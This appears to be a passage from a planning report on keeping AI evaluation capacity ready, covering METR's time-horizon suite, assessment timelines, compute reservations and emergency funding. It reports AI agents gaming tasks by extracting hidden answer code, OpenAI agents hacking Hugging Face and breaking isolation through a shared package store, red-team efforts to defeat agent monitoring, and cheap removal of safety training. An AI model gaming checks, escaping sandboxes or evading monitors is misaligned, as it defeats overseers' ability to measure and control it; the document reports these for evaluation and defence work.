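| Human baselines (times for skilled people) | Years, if the task stays the same | New tasks need new baselines |
| Software that runs models on tasks | 1–3 months | Companies change how outsiders connect to their models |
| Secure computers | Months | New models get better at breaking out |
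| Scoring rules | Months | Models find new ways to cheat |
| Reviewers | 6–12 months without practice | They change jobs or lose touch with current models |
| Report templates | Years | New kinds of evidence or new laws |

Templates take little effort to keep ready. When METR tested GPT-5 before its release in 2025, it sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist". The answers made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). Another evaluator could probably reuse much of such a list years later. Written security rules also stay usable over time, and METR published its approach to protecting confidential information in February 2026.

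The computers themselves need regular testing. In the July incident, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found each other through a shared store of software packages. METR has tested its own defences by asking AI agents to hack its infrastructure, one of eight open-ended challenges listed in its *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June.

### Decay in METR's time-horizon suite

METR's best-known measurement is the 50% time horizon. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long a skilled person takes. METR estimates it by fitting a curve that is roughly

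P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where P is the chance that the model succeeds, t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is 50%.

The estimate is reliable only if the suite has enough tasks longer than h. METR's suite in the first half of 2026 had 228 tasks, but only five took people 16 hours or more. If a model solves three of those five, its true success rate on such tasks could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

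In June 2026, METR ran the suite on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
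| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

The middle interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR didn't consider any of the three estimates robust. It still concluded from the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had shared that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals. An organization that had lost its access would have had only the trend, so a stored copy of the suite would have been nearly useless for this purpose.

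The selection of tasks was also a weakness. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post about an earlier version, counted just 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most at the time. Many were hacking puzzles or machine-learning jobs, which developers already train their models to do, so a model could improve a lot on these tasks without improving as much at other work.

When a test suite is updated, new scores may not be comparable with old ones. In January 2026, METR added longer tasks to its suite, removed flawed ones and changed the software that ran them. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the time-horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The ratio between the two estimates therefore grew 3.6-fold (1.55 / 0.43), though neither model had changed. Anyone who updates a suite should run the old and new versions on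 the same few models, including some open-weight ones.

It also helps to save the result of every task, not only the final estimate. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the 228 tasks with data from 26 AI systems. He found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for the systems, so raising a system's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. He recommends reading any horizon alongside plots that check whether the time humans take is a good measure of difficulty, particularly as suites add longer tasks.

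METR updated the suite again in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) lists 11 contributors to that work. Models can't yet update the suite themselves. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which is a reason to keep human reviewers for anything that takes judgement.

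An organization can estimate how long its task suite will remain useful. If the best model's time horizon is h hours and doubles every d months, and the longest tasks the suite covers well take L hours, the suite has about d × log₂(L/h) months left. METR's original plot gave a doubling time of four months. At that rate, a suite with good coverage up to 16 hours would last eight months if the best model's horizon were 4 hours. To last a year, it would need good coverage of tasks eight times as long as the current horizon.

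Old tasks can still be useful for weaker models and for other purposes. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February describes a test in which METR gave agents hidden side jobs alongside tasks from an existing suite and checked whether a second model noticed. It doesn't matter much for that test if the main task has become easy.

### How long two real assessments took

METR's first Frontier Risk Report covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The assessment window ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026, and METR published the report nine weeks later, on 19 May. In those nine weeks, METR finished private reports for the companies, waited for them to decide what it could disclose, and wrote the public version. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication.

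METR used six benchmarks, two of them from other organizations, as well as its eight challenges. It also drew on a separate three-week exercise in which a METR staff member tried to defeat Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents. METR's summary gives no headcount, so readers can't work out how much labour the 13 weeks involved. They also can't tell whether a fifth company took part, because participants could leave without METR saying so.

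The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack was much faster. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the dates, which are counted here from the agreement with OpenAI.

| Date | Day | Step | Agent records available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 July | 0 | Agreement, first visit begins | About 80 |
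| 1 August | 3 | First private report | About 285 |
| 7 August | 9 | Second private report, after another visit | About 285 |
| 19 August | 21 | Third private report, after the last visit | About 1,300 |
| 26 August | 28 | Publication | About 1,300 |

The readiness time depends on which of these reports counts as the first useful result. The first report took three days, but the investigators said they couldn't draw confident conclusions from it. The second was better, but they suspected that their records were missing most of the relevant activity, and OpenAI later said they had about 30% of it. A cautious planner should therefore allow 21 days for a result that the investigators trusted, and 28 for one that anybody else could read.

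The investigators found the gap with a simple check that other teams could copy. They drew 100 random messages from the agents' shared message board and tried to identify which agent wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to an author in their records. When they repeated the check on the larger set with a new sample of 100, they found a likely author for 99.

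Preparation probably saved a lot of time. The day before the agreement, METR had published a proposal for investigating an AI system's behaviour after an incident. The Decoder covered the proposal in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Six of the inquiry's seven questions closely resembled questions in the proposal. The Frontier Risk Report had no established template, but it also covered four companies, so the template can't be the only reason one took four weeks and the other 13.

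Several things still had to be built or fixed on the spot. The records had no times for individual actions, so the investigators reconstructed the times. OpenAI's filters against hacking at first interfered with the AI model the investigators used to analyse the attack, so OpenAI had to give them a version without the filters. It also raised the limit on how much text they could process per minute from 40 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one) to 400 million.

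Reading time limited the investigators most. Their AI agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators ran out of time to read much of the output from three of their 12 searches. The agents also made mistakes, such as leaving a large amount of data out of an early chart. METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but three people couldn't have read the records themselves in six days. An organization that prepares software but doesn't arrange for extra reviewers would have the same problem.

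Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) puts the final report at 91 pages, but even that report left out important questions. The investigators couldn't query the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it, and they had to ask for data because they had no direct access to OpenAI's systems. The agreed scope excluded how training had produced the behaviour, earlier incidents in training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards.

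A more recent case suggests that broader questions take far more staff time. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. If they worked there full-time, that is 44 staff-weeks, compared with fewer than four on site at OpenAI. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), they published on 5 November, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative.

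The earlier assumption that a working organization with slack could be ready in three to five weeks is thus plausible if the question is narrow, the company cooperates, and the team is experienced. But a company that has cut back its safety work might not cooperate, and the outside team might never have used the tools.

### A maintenance routine

The task set needs to be renewed before it fails. Harder tasks take months to prepare, so a sensible time to start is when the best public model's horizon reaches half of L, which leaves one doubling time to build replacements. Someone also needs to check that the new tasks can be solved. ExploitGym is the hacking benchmark that OpenAI's agents were attempting in July, and its developers estimate that 30–40% of the targets are impossible to break into in the intended way. The agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually been given one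 of these targets.

Every quarter, two people should run the suite on a newly released model. A yearly check would often come too late, because at a four-month doubling time, time horizons grow eightfold in a year, compared with about 1.7-fold in a quarter. The testers don't need permission if the model is public. METR lists 15 model evaluation reports since March 2023, and it did three of them, all on Chinese models, without the developers' involvement.

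Each run should include one open-weight model from the previous quarter as a control. If its score changes noticeably more than it normally does between repeated runs, the tools have probably changed. Reviewers should read every apparent success on the longest tasks to look for cheating, and report the score under all three treatments in the GPT-5.6 Sol table.

Once a year, four people from another organization who have never used the tools should spend two weeks running an assessment with them. The people who maintain the tools can watch, but they shouldn't help in the first week. The organizers should plant some faults beforehand, based on what has gone wrong in practice:

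- a task that nobody can solve;
- a successful run in which the model cheated;
- a set of agent records with a third of the entries missing.

A team fails the test if it doesn't notice the missing records, even if it quickly produces a neat report. The reservists' yearly exercise could include this test if enough reservists are new to the tools.

The organizers should start timing when they call the team. They should record how long it takes to get a model running, to produce a score the reviewers trust, and to finish a draft report. They should give funders the time to a trusted score as the readiness time, along with the date of the rehearsal. If the latest rehearsal took six weeks, the organization shouldn't promise three just because its own experts once managed it.

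### Staff and cost

The estimate below is for a small suite and assumes the earlier figure of $300,000 per person and 44 working weeks a year. Ten of the new tasks take a person 20 hours each, and five take 120 hours each. Three people, at $150 an hour each, attempt every task to set the baseline. These are planning assumptions, not METR's costs.

| Yearly work | Staff-weeks | Payments to testers |
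|---|---|---|
| Build and check 15 new tasks | 60 | $360,000 |
| Maintain software and secure computers | 22 | – |
| Four quarterly runs | 16 | – |
| Prepare and hold the rehearsal | 10 | – |
| Update scoring rules and templates | 2 | – |
| Total | 110 | $360,000 |

That amounts to two and a half full-time people, or $750,000. Payments to testers bring the total to about $1.1 million, roughly a ninth of the budget of the American government's testing centre. At Resolution's in-person rate for senior engineers, it would be about $1.5 million before overheads.

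The estimate may well be too low. Eleven people contributed to METR's November update, although they may not have worked on it full-time, and the update was more ambitious than this routine. The five longest tasks account for $270,000 of the payments to testers, and that cost will grow as models improve. The organization could save $180,000 by having one person attempt each of these tasks instead of three, but then one unusually fast or slow tester could distort the baseline.

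The total also excludes the cost of running the models, which can be large in an emergency. The Hugging Face investigators used about $400,000 worth of computing in six days, which OpenAI provided for free.

### Sharing tools without sharing every mistake

Small organizations don't all need to build the same tools. METR has released Hawk, its software for running large-scale evaluations, for others to use, including at least one government unit it was intended for. METR also worked with Epoch AI to build MirrorCode, which requires an agent to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code.

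If five organizations each followed the whole routine alone, they would spend about $5.6 million a year between them. Sharing the tasks, baselines, software, scoring rules and templates would reduce the total to about $1.8 million: $930,000 for the shared work, and $180,000 for each organization to do its own quarterly runs and rehearsal. One organization could maintain the hacking tasks and another the biology tasks, as long as every task uses the same format and any of the five can run it.

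Common standards also make it easier for one team to continue another's work. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions STREAM, a standard for reporting evaluations, and AEF-1, a standard for the conditions of outside evaluations. If two reports describe the model version, number of attempts and scoring rule in the same way, a new team can see what it has to repeat.

But a flaw in a shared tool affects everyone who uses it. Suppose three organizations each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous ability. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1%. If they all use the same faulty test, that chance could be as high as 10%, and their agreement would make the wrong answer look well supported. Many people already rely on METR's time-horizon work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how researchers, engineers and businesspeople repost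 METR's chart, and quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calling it the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI.

Each organization should therefore write about a fifth of its tasks itself and keep them private. That would be three of the 15 new tasks, or about 12 staff-weeks a year plus the cost of testers. If a model does well on the shared tasks and badly on the private ones, the developer may have trained it on tasks similar to the shared ones, or one of the sets may be faulty. At least one organization should also run a sample of the shared tasks with different software and score them independently. Hawk's code can be public, but the answers to the shared tasks should stay among the organizations that use them, because a developer could train on anything they publish.

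## Reserving computing power

Most experiments on open-weight models run on rented AI chips, which were often impossible to get at short notice in early 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by a research firm that also helps AI labs find chips, describes a search for just 64 of Nvidia's older H100 or H200 chips. Half of the providers contacted had sold out, and customers had already booked all the chips due to come online until August or September. An organization that starts looking for chips only after a company drops its safety work could therefore have staff ready but no chips for their experiments.

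### How much each kind of work needs

Theory and test design need almost no computing power. An organization can test a closed model without its own chips, because the model runs on the company's computers, but somebody has to pay for that use. In the Hugging Face inquiry, it cost about $400,000.

For open-weight models, a planner can use the memory and speed of an H100 GPU to estimate how much computing power is needed. The H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and in practice does roughly 400 trillion operations a second, about 40% of its rated speed.

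Memory determines how many chips a team needs at once. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills 1,000 gigabytes. Holding it takes at least 13 80-gigabyte H100s, or 16 in practice, because they usually come in servers of eight. Retraining every parameter with the usual method takes about 16 bytes per parameter, because the software also has to track how each one is changing. That requires at least 200 chips, not counting working space, and 512 would leave comfortable room.

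The number of operations a project requires determines how many chip-hours it needs. In 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of more than 400 interpretability tools. Building it took roughly 44,000 H100 chip-hours, about 15% of the computing used to train one of the models it covers. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers at EleutherAI, UK AISI and elsewhere trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data without dangerous biology, which takes about 16,000 chip-hours per model. Small alterations to an existing model need far fewer chip-hours. *Badllama 3* (2024) describes stripping the safety training from a model with 70 billion parameters in half an hour on one chip, which gives evaluators a helpful-only version to test.

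| Work | Chips at once | Chip-hours | Cost at $2.74 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove refusals from a 70-billion-parameter model | 1 | Under 1 | Under $3 |
| Run a trillion-parameter model for a week of tests | 16 | 2,700 | $7,000 |
| Train a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch | 64 for 10 days | 16,000 | $43,000 |
| Build tools on the scale of Gemma Scope | 64 for four weeks | 44,000 | $120,000 |
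| Retrain all of a trillion-parameter model | 512 for two weeks | 172,000 | $470,000 |

The five jobs together take about 235,000 chip-hours, which is only 5% of what 512 chips supply in a year. Failed attempts could easily triple the total, to 16%. A takeover team is therefore more likely to need a lot of chips for a couple of weeks than all year. With 64 chips, it could do every job in the table except the last.

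### Six ways to get chips

The delays below are rough estimates, and prices are per H100-hour unless the table gives another unit.

| Method | Price | Delay | Restrictions | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term reservation | About $2.74 | Days, or months in a shortage | Usually a year or more, often with prepayment | The provider, if it fails or the contract allows it |
| Right to buy later | A yearly fee, then an agreed price | As agreed, perhaps a week | Small buyers may have to negotiate their own terms | The provider |
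| Owned machines | $25,000–35,000 per chip, plus the server | Months | Needs space, electricity and engineers | Nobody, unless the building's owner does |
| Public research computer | Free | Weeks to months | Approved research, shared with others | The government |
| Shared nonprofit cluster | Free or at cost | Days to weeks | Quotas and queues | The nonprofit or its funders |
| Company credits | Free | Days to weeks | Usually only for the company's own models | The company |

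The price of a reservation depends heavily on when the buyer signs. SemiAnalysis put one-year H100 contracts at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 by March 2026. By mid-October, an index of actual rentals had reached $2.74, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Rental prices for the newer H200 rose much faster, by 160% between January and October, according to data in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

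Prices may be starting to fall. In late November SpaceX reportedly cut its rates for small clusters of Nvidia's latest Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026) cites analysts who think the cut only brings small customers closer to what large ones already pay, and don't see it as a collapse. Even so, a three-year contract signed this autumn could prove expensive. A nonprofit could split its reservation into several one-year contracts that end in different months, so that it never has to renew everything when prices peak.

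A reservation also depends on the provider staying in business. Many sellers are "neoclouds", companies that mainly rent out AI chips, and they borrow heavily to build their data centres. IT-Online's *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds’ finances are under pressure* (2026) quotes an analyst's warning that neoclouds may not deliver capacity they have already sold if lenders reduce their lending. The buyer should therefore keep the prepayment small and refundable, and check the contract for termination clauses. Sen reports in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* that Elon Musk said either side can end SpaceX's computing agreements.

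With a right to buy later, the provider would charge a yearly fee and promise to supply a set number of chips within a week at a fixed price. Amazon sells something similar, but the customer prepays for set dates, so it would suit a planned exercise better than an emergency. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists Amazon's price as $5.97 an hour.

Financial markets may soon offer protection against price rises, but not against shortages. CME Group (2026), which runs commodity exchanges, announced futures contracts that each represent a month's rent for one chip. finanzen.at's *CME startet Compute-Futures* (2026) reports that the contracts would settle in cash, so a holder would receive money if rents rose but would still have to find chips. Trading was due to start on 5 October but did not, because the contracts lacked regulatory approval. Campbell's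 *Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* had reported that they would miss the date for this reason.

Owning chips avoids most of these problems if the organization uses them constantly. Spheron (2026), a company that rents out chips, found H100 cards on sale in July for $25,000 to $35,000. That is 12 to 18 months' rent at $2.74 an hour, before the cost of the server, electricity and staff. SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* reports a quote from China for a complete H100 machine equal to 40 months' rent at the highest local rate, but warns that one quote isn't enough to judge the market. Owning 512 chips for an emergency would probably be a mistake, but one or two servers could be worthwhile for hazardous work that shouldn't run on somebody else's computers.

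### Free computing

Public research computers are free but not designed for emergencies. The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), led in its pilot phase by the National Science Foundation, gives American researchers time on government machines and donated commercial ones. Britain's Isambard-AI, in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips. An organization that needed 512 of them would be asking for more than 9% of the machine, and other researchers would already be using most of it. An outside organization should get a small project approved in advance, so that in an emergency it has working accounts and only needs to ask for more time.

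Public support can also depend on the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic were among the NAIRR pilot's original partners, so they could withdraw part of what it offers.

Shared nonprofit clusters are run by people who understand the work. The Center for AI Safety, for example, has let outside safety researchers use its chips. Sharing works well when members need the chips at different times, but after companies drop safety work, they might all need them in the same week. The members should agree beforehand who goes first, and a group taking over dropped work should probably get priority over one that can wait a month.

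Credits from an AI company are the riskiest source of computing power. OpenAI gave the Hugging Face investigators all the computing power they used, but it wanted that inquiry to happen. A company that has just dropped a safety programme can stop its credits the same day, and a group that relied on them would lose capacity when it needed more. The organization should use any credits it gets but count them as zero in its emergency plan. Credits from Amazon's or Google's cloud business are somewhat safer if OpenAI is the company pulling back, but both companies are large investors in Anthropic.

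### When a reservation pays for itself

Let r be the price of a reserved hour, d the price of an on-demand hour, and u the share of reserved hours that the team uses. Reserving N chips for H hours costs N × H × r, however little the team uses them. Buying only the hours it needs costs N × H × u × d. Reserving is therefore cheaper when u is greater than r/d.

With round numbers, reserving 512 chips at $2 an hour would cost about $9.0 million a year. If the team uses them 40% of the time, the same hours on demand at $3 would cost about $5.4 million. The guarantee of supply would then cost an extra $3.6 million or so a year, and reserving would be cheaper only if the team used the chips more than 67% of the time.

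The next table uses October's prices and assumes that reserved chips cost $2.74 each per hour, or $12.3 million a year for 512 chips. The index behind the $2.74 may mix contracts of different lengths, so a one-year quote could differ. The $3.53 is the median advertised price that EconoTimes reported, and the $4.50 is the provider Nebius's on-demand price since October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026).

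| Price without a reservation | Use needed to break even | Cost at 40% use | Cost of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.53 (median advertised) | 78% | $6.3 million | $6.0 million |
| $4.50 (Nebius) | 61% | $8.1 million | $4.2 million |
| $5.97 (Amazon, prepaid) | 46% | $10.7 million | $1.6 million |

An emergency reserve will rarely reach these levels of use, so it almost always costs more than buying on demand. It is useful because on-demand chips may not be available. Posted prices don't show this, because providers leave them unchanged for long periods, as SemiAnalysis explains. A price of $4.50 can stay on a website for weeks while the provider has nothing to rent.

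The organization can check availability by trying to rent all 512 chips on demand for an hour when it runs its quarterly evaluations. At Nebius' price that would cost about $2,300, although some providers require a longer rental. If the attempt fails two quarters in a row, the case for a reservation is much stronger. For 64 chips, the guarantee would cost only about $0.5 million a year at the same prices.

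### Lending out idle hours

If 512 reserved chips are used 40% of the time, they sit idle for about 2.7 million chip-hours a year. If the organization lends out half of those hours at $2 each, it earns $2.7 million and reduces the cost of the guarantee from $4.2 million to $1.5 million. Two dollars is a guess at what borrowers would pay for chips they might have to give back.

Income from idle hours lowers the break-even share from r/d to (r − k)/(d − k), where k is the average income per idle hour, including the hours nobody borrows. Here k is $1, so the reservation pays for itself at 50% use instead of 61%.

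Lending only makes sense if the organization can get the chips back. A takeover team won't need 512 chips while it is still working out what the company dropped, so the loan agreement could be fairly generous:

- Borrowers return 64 chips within 24 hours of a recall and the rest within seven days.
- Borrowers' software saves its progress every hour, and the lender can stop any job at the deadline without asking.
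- The lender recalls all the chips once a year as a drill, without warning.
- AI companies can't borrow, because the one that pulls back might be holding the chips.

The organization also needs its provider's permission to sublet. SemiAnalysis reports that some renters already divide up their clusters and sublet parts of them. Other safety groups would be the most natural borrowers, but the organization shouldn't rely on those that might be needed in the same emergency. Lending income is uncertain because borrowers will pay much less when chips are plentiful.

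### What extra computing buys

The calculations so far assume that every chip-hour is equally useful, which is unlikely. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models where a company should get extra computing power for safety. In the model, one company divides its chips among capability research (50%), safety research (5%) and customers (45%) during 18 months of very rapid progress. A regulator tries to minimize the chance of a catastrophe while limiting how much service customers lose and how late each new capability arrives.

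In the model, safety knowledge grows at this multiple of its normal speed:

y = ψ + (1 − ψ) × (s/s₀)^α

Here s is safety's share of the chips, s₀ is its normal share of 5%, ψ is the part of safety progress that needs no dedicated computing, and α sets how quickly returns diminish. Gan assumes that ψ and α are both one half, so doubling the safety share to 10% speeds up learning by about 21%. If nine-tenths of safety progress needs no dedicated computing, doubling the share speeds up learning by only 4%.

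Gan finds that who should give up the chips can depend on how much safety progress needs dedicated computing. In the baseline, taking them from customers is cheaper if customers can use the chips that capability research no longer needs after the 18 months. If nine-tenths of safety progress needs no dedicated computing, taking them from capability research is always cheaper, because extra chips add little and slower capability research gives all the safety work more time.

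Extra computing power for safety work also helps more if it is used early. If the company raises the safety share to a constant 14.8%, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. If it uses more of the extra computing power early, for the same loss to customers, the chance falls to 51%. The 75% is an assumption from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so none of these figures is a forecast. But the case for acting early applies more generally, because early knowledge reduces all the risk that comes later. This is a reason to have a small number of chips ready immediately, even if more would be available after a few months.

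If Gan's formula also held for an outside reserve, 128 chips would produce 75% of the learning that 512 do, at a quarter of the cost. The $9.2 million saved would pay for about 30 people at $300,000 each. This is only a rough guide, because Gan chose the value of ψ instead of measuring it. Gan's example of learning without dedicated computing is a company studying its deployed models. Outsiders often can't do that, so they may depend on chips more than the formula suggests.

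The model also leaves out the problem a reserve is meant to solve. Safety's share can't fall below 5%, so the company can't pull back from safety work, and the company has no aims that conflict with the regulator's. The model includes no outside organizations, represents rivals only as a deadline, and doesn't account for whether anyone is available to use the extra chips.

Gan's figures for Anthropic are useful even without the model. The company spent $5.56 billion on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, and at least 73% of its computing spending in the first half of the year went to uses other than serving paying customers. Safety work used about 6% of its research computing, by Anthropic's rough count for one week. If all of that 73% was research, safety computing cost around $240 million a quarter. A reserve of 512 chips costs about $3 million a quarter, a little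 over 1% as much. A reserve that a nonprofit could afford would not make up for a large cut to Anthropic's safety computing, but it could sustain some projects that need a few hundred chips or fewer.

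## Arranging money that can move within weeks

An outside organization has to pay for staff and chips before any new grant arrives. In the invented programme, 15 people at $300,000 a year and 64 reserved chips at October's price would cost about $6 million a year, or $1.5 million for the first three months. Funders have that much to give. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to its AI safety work in August 2026 alone, about as much as in all of 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion for the year, up from $168 million in 2024. Getting the money quickly is harder, because even a fast grant can take six to eight weeks to reach a bank account.

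### From request to bank account

A funder has to assess the proposal, check for conflicts of interest, confirm that it can legally pay the recipient, and transfer the money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF, 2026) gives unusually clear timelines for most of these steps. It organizes grants mainly for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and expects to distribute $20–40 million in its 2026 rounds. A full round takes six to eight months.

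The Survival and Flourishing Fund also offers "speculation grants" all year. Volunteers each have a budget and can approve a request without waiting for the next funding round. That round determines how much goes back into each budget, which presumably encourages volunteers to choose grants that its assessors will also like. Most applicants hear back within a few weeks to a month, and a charity typically gets its money about 20 business days after approval.

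A charity that waits three weeks for an answer and four for the transfer has the money after seven weeks. If the money comes from a donor-advised fund (an account at a charity, which must check the recipient before it pays), the checks can add one to three months, for a total wait of up to 20 weeks. A researcher on an H-1B visa who lost a job at the start would have about 11 days of the 60-day grace period left after seven weeks, and none long before week 20.

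Applicants need charity status or a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives and manages money for a project without that status. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also requires grantees to publish their work under open licences by default. It makes exceptions, and a team that works on hazardous tests should agree on one with the fund before it needs the money.

Other funders can decide faster or make smaller grants. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues report a median response time of 29 days at the Long-Term Future Fund between January 2022 and April 2023. The fund paid out $12.2 million in 327 grants. The average grant, $37,000, would pay one of the hypothetical programme's engineers for about six weeks.

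Coefficient Giving has become much faster this year. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Twelve days after first speaking with Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, it approved $10 million for him to set up an AI safety institute. But the 12 days don't include the transfer, and few applicants have comparable credentials. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an essay in the newsletter Inside the Black Box, describes a much worse experience. The founder of Coordinal Research, a small safety organization, wrote in May 2026 that six-month grant cycles with no contact in between had used up his savings. Coefficient Giving had declined his request for $1 million.

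| Step | Fast | Slow | What to do beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | 12 days | 6–8 months | Have a funder assess the plan and its leaders now |
| Conflict checks | Days | Weeks | Declare shareholdings and past employers |
| Legal form | None, for an existing charity | Months, for a new one | Sign an agreement with a fiscal sponsor |
| Transfer | About 4 weeks | 4 months or more | Complete the donor-advised fund's checks |

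The times for conflict checks and new charities are rough estimates. Assessment is the step most likely to slow down in an emergency, because a few people do most of it. The Counterfactual, another newsletter, puts the number of AI safety grantmakers at roughly 30 to 60, and Coefficient Giving says staff time is its main constraint. If several companies cut safety work in the same month, the same few people would have to assess every proposal.

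### Five ways to arrange the money

The times below are rough estimates for an organization that already has charity status.

| Instrument | Time to get cash | Cost in quiet years | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small discretionary grant | 3–8 weeks | Almost nothing | Too small, or the grantmaker is busy |
| Pre-approved grant with a trigger | 1–4 weeks | Yearly checks, and money the donor must keep available | A dispute over whether the trigger was met |
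| Committed credit line | Days | A yearly fee | The loan falls due before a grant arrives |
| Multi-year general support | None, if already paid | Less freedom for the donor | Ordinary projects use it up |
| The organization's own reserve | None | Money it can't spend on research | The board spends it on something else |

Discretionary grants work best when the person closest to the project can approve them. The Future Fund (2022), financed by the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave outside grantmakers budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars and approved their choices by default after screening them for risks. A few budgets of that size could pay for the first three months of the invented programme. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) pools money from several donors and aims to move quickly. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient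 Giving admits that it was slow to expand its technical safety grants and credits AISTOF with funding some of that work earlier. This suggests that AISTOF is good at spotting what other funders miss, but it doesn't show how many days a grant takes.

A pre-approved grant lets the funder do its assessment before a company drops the work. The funder and the organization agree in advance on the amount, the staff and the evidence required for payment, such as confirmation by two people with direct knowledge of the pullback. Someone outside the organization should judge that evidence, because the organization gains from declaring an emergency. The agreement should also set a payment deadline, since the money could otherwise arrive a month after approval. Some funding already comes with conditions. For example, part of Resolution's money depends on successful hiring. SFF also pledges to match outside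 donations at a set rate, such as two to one, but these pledges pay out only if other donors give.

A credit line is fast, but someone has to repay it. Borrowing $1.5 million for six months at 8% a year would cost $60,000 in interest. A bank might also charge 1% a year, or $15,000, to keep the line open, and would probably want a foundation to guarantee a small nonprofit's loan. Borrowing is reasonable if a funder has approved a grant and only the transfer is late. Otherwise, the organization could lose the programme and be unable to repay the loan.

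Only multi-year support and reserves let an organization take up dropped work the same day. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, Redwood Research's tax filings show revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024. Redwood still spent $2.9 million in 2024, and its assets fell from $12 million to $6.5 million over two years. The essay treats this as evidence of fragile funding, but it could also be partly bookkeeping, since a nonprofit may record a multi-year grant as revenue in the year it receives the promise. Either way, Redwood could keep paying its researchers because it had savings.

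A sensible combination for the invented programme would be a $1.5 million reserve for the first three months and a pre-approved $4.5 million grant for the other nine. The funder would then have three months to release the grant, which is enough even for a fairly slow donor-advised fund.

### What happened after FTX collapsed

FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and its Future Fund collapsed with it. Fortune (2022) reported that the fund had awarded $160 million by 1 September. According to Longterm Wiki's *FTX Future Fund*, about $32 million of the first $132 million went to AI safety. At the same ratio, $39 million of the $160 million would have been for AI safety. Some of that had already reached grantees, so $39 million is best treated as an upper limit on the promised AI safety money that was lost.

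Larger figures can be misleading. *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* cites a New York Times report that FTX had given or promised over $530 million to more than 70 AI organizations, but $500 million of this went to Anthropic. Longterm Wiki reports that about $160 million in committed grants never reached recipients, but this is the same as the total awarded, so the wiki has probably confused the two.

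It isn't clear how much of the FTX money other funders replaced. Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, invited applications from grantees who had lost promised money and from those who had received money but wanted to set it aside for FTX's creditors. It recommended $753,162 to help individual grantees change careers. That is only a small part of what it replaced, because Open Philanthropy lists its replacement grants to organizations separately, and it covers more fields than AI safety.

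Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky announced a pause on most new commitments in AI safety, biosecurity and related community building in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* (2022). His *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (2023) announced the end of the pause on 30 January, about eleven weeks later. During the pause, Open Philanthropy kept its existing promises, considered urgent requests, and paid to avoid costly disruption to its core grantees. Established grantees were therefore fairly safe, but a new organization could have waited almost three months just to be considered.

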